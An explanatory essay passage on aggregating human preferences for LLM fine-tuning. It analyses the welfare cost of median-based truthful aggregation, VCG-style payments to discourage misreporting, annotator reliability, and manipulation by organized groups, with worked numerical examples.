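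### What the median costs in welfare

If all groups answer truthfully, the theorem bounds the utilitarian suboptimality by a constant times

√(d log(M/δ) / M) + M × C* × √((d + log(M/δ)) / n),

where C* is the largest of the groups' coverage coefficients for the best policy. The same bound holds when groups exaggerate without changing any signs, since that only makes the signs easier to estimate. With honest answers and an ordinary average, separate estimation gives C* √((d + log(M/δ))/n), so truthfulness adds the first term and multiplies the second by M. The table compares the two for d = 10 and δ = 0.05, with C* and the constants equal to one.

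| Groups M | Median: error left with unlimited comparisons | Median: comparisons per group to bring the second term to 0.1 | Average of honest answers: comparisons per group for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.2 | 186,000 | 1,500 |
| 101 | 0.87 | 18 million | 1,800 |
| 1,001 | 0.31 | 2 billion | 2,000 |

Adding groups reduces the first term but increases the second. The bound goes to zero only if M grows and n grows faster than dM².

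The factor M is probably avoidable. The proof adds up the effects of all the groups' errors on the median, but if every group's weight on a feature is wrong by at most t, the median is also wrong by at most t. When the features vary independently and equally, this bound reduces the factor from M to at most √d, so 1,001 groups would need about 20,000 comparisons each instead of 2 billion.

The first term reflects a real loss in welfare, because a median does not account for how much people care. The proof treats the groups' weights as independent draws from one distribution and relies on the unstated assumption that the distribution's median equals its mean. Suppose that 60% of groups have a weight of 1 on a feature and 40% have a weight of −2, and that policies can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The median is 1, so the algorithm sets the feature to 1 and average welfare is −0.2. Setting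 it to −1 would give 0.2. This loss of 0.4 does not shrink with more groups or comparisons.

### Paying for influence

Payments can get people to report their preferences truthfully while still maximizing welfare. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) argues that payments are usually necessary because groups otherwise have an incentive to misreport. Park and colleagues design payments for a different kind of feedback, in which each person reports a probability for every candidate answer instead of choosing one.

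People can also manipulate these reports. One of the aggregation rules takes the lowest probability that anyone gives to each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If one person's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else reports (0.2, 0.8), honest reporting gives (1/3, 2/3). By reporting (13/15, 2/15) instead, that person makes the result (0.6, 0.4), which is their true opinion.

To prevent this, Park and colleagues adapt the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory, which charges each person for the harm they cause to others. Let P_j be person j's report and D(P_j, q) its distance from a possible result q. The mechanism selects the result A that minimizes the total distance to all the reports, and person i pays

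c_i = Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, A) − min_q Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, q).

(The published formula has P_i inside the sums, but the VCG definition it adapts requires P_j.) The second sum is how far the others would be from the result if person i had not taken part.

Park and colleagues assume that a person with true opinion p_i has utility −D(p_i, A) − c_i. Substituting the payment gives

−[D(p_i, A) + Σ_{j≠i} D(P_j, A)] + a term that person i cannot affect.

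So person i wants the result that minimizes the sum in brackets. The mechanism selects that result if person i reports p_i, whatever the others report.

Suppose there are two possible answers and D is the squared difference in the probability of the first, so A is the average report. Two people report 0.2, and the third truly believes 0.8.

| Third person's report | Result | Distance from 0.8 | Payment | Total loss |
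|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.080 | 0.240 |
| 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.111 | 0.142 | 0.253 |

Without the payment, exaggerating would reduce the loss from 0.160 to 0.111. With it, honesty is better.

The payment is never negative, so people pay to take part. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect it as a tax, or that an AI company could adjust what it pays annotators. Adding a fixed wage would not change the incentives. They do not test the payments in their experiments.

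### Annotators and organized groups

The two approaches rely on different assumptions about what people want. Most paid annotators probably have little reason to steer the policy, since each is one of thousands and may never use the product, but their answers can be unreliable for other reasons. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) warns that unclear instructions lead annotators to mix their own judgments with guesses about what the designers want. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. Using a median may reduce the effect of a few such annotators, but a proof that no one gains by lying is of little use against careless answers.

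Charges can be deducted from annotators' wages, but the payment rule of Park and colleagues could encourage annotators to misreport. An annotator who cares about money and not about the policy would minimize c_i alone. In the numerical example, the third person would report 0.2 and pay nothing, and the data would no longer show the disagreement. Payment schemes for subjective answers, such as the Bayesian truth serum that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions, seem better suited to this case because they do not require annotators to care about the outcome. Charging for each answer may also be impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) instead adjusts workers' weights over repeated rounds, which requires the same workers to keep taking part.

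Organized groups, such as political parties or industry associations, are much more likely to fit the strategic model. They care about the policy, can learn how the algorithm works, and can tell their members how to answer. But the assumption about payments is less plausible for them, because money matters more to some groups than to others. If the payment counts only half as much to the third person in the example, that person loses 0.200 by reporting honestly and 0.182 by reporting 1.0, so a rich group would exaggerate.

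Groups can also coordinate. Suppose two participants believe 0.8 and two believe 0.2. With honest reports, each loses 0.12 in distance and payment combined. If the first two both report 1.0, their losses fall to 0.093 each, because each one's exaggeration makes the other's influence look less harmful.

The median is open to vote trading. Let three groups have weights (5, −1), (−1, 5) and (−1, −1) on two features that a policy can set anywhere from −1 to 1. If all groups report honestly, both medians are −1, and the first two groups get −4 each. If each of those two pretends to like the other's favourite feature, both medians become positive and they get 4 each. No group gains by lying alone, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. Here the trade even raises average welfare, from −2 to 2, because it lets the groups express how much they care. In other cases, a trade could lower it.

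The welfare bound for the median is also weak for organized groups. These groups are usually few and are not independent draws from a population, so their median weight need not be close to the average. Surveying a random sample of each group's members, instead of letting its leaders choose who answers, would make coordinated lies harder, though members could still exaggerate on their own.
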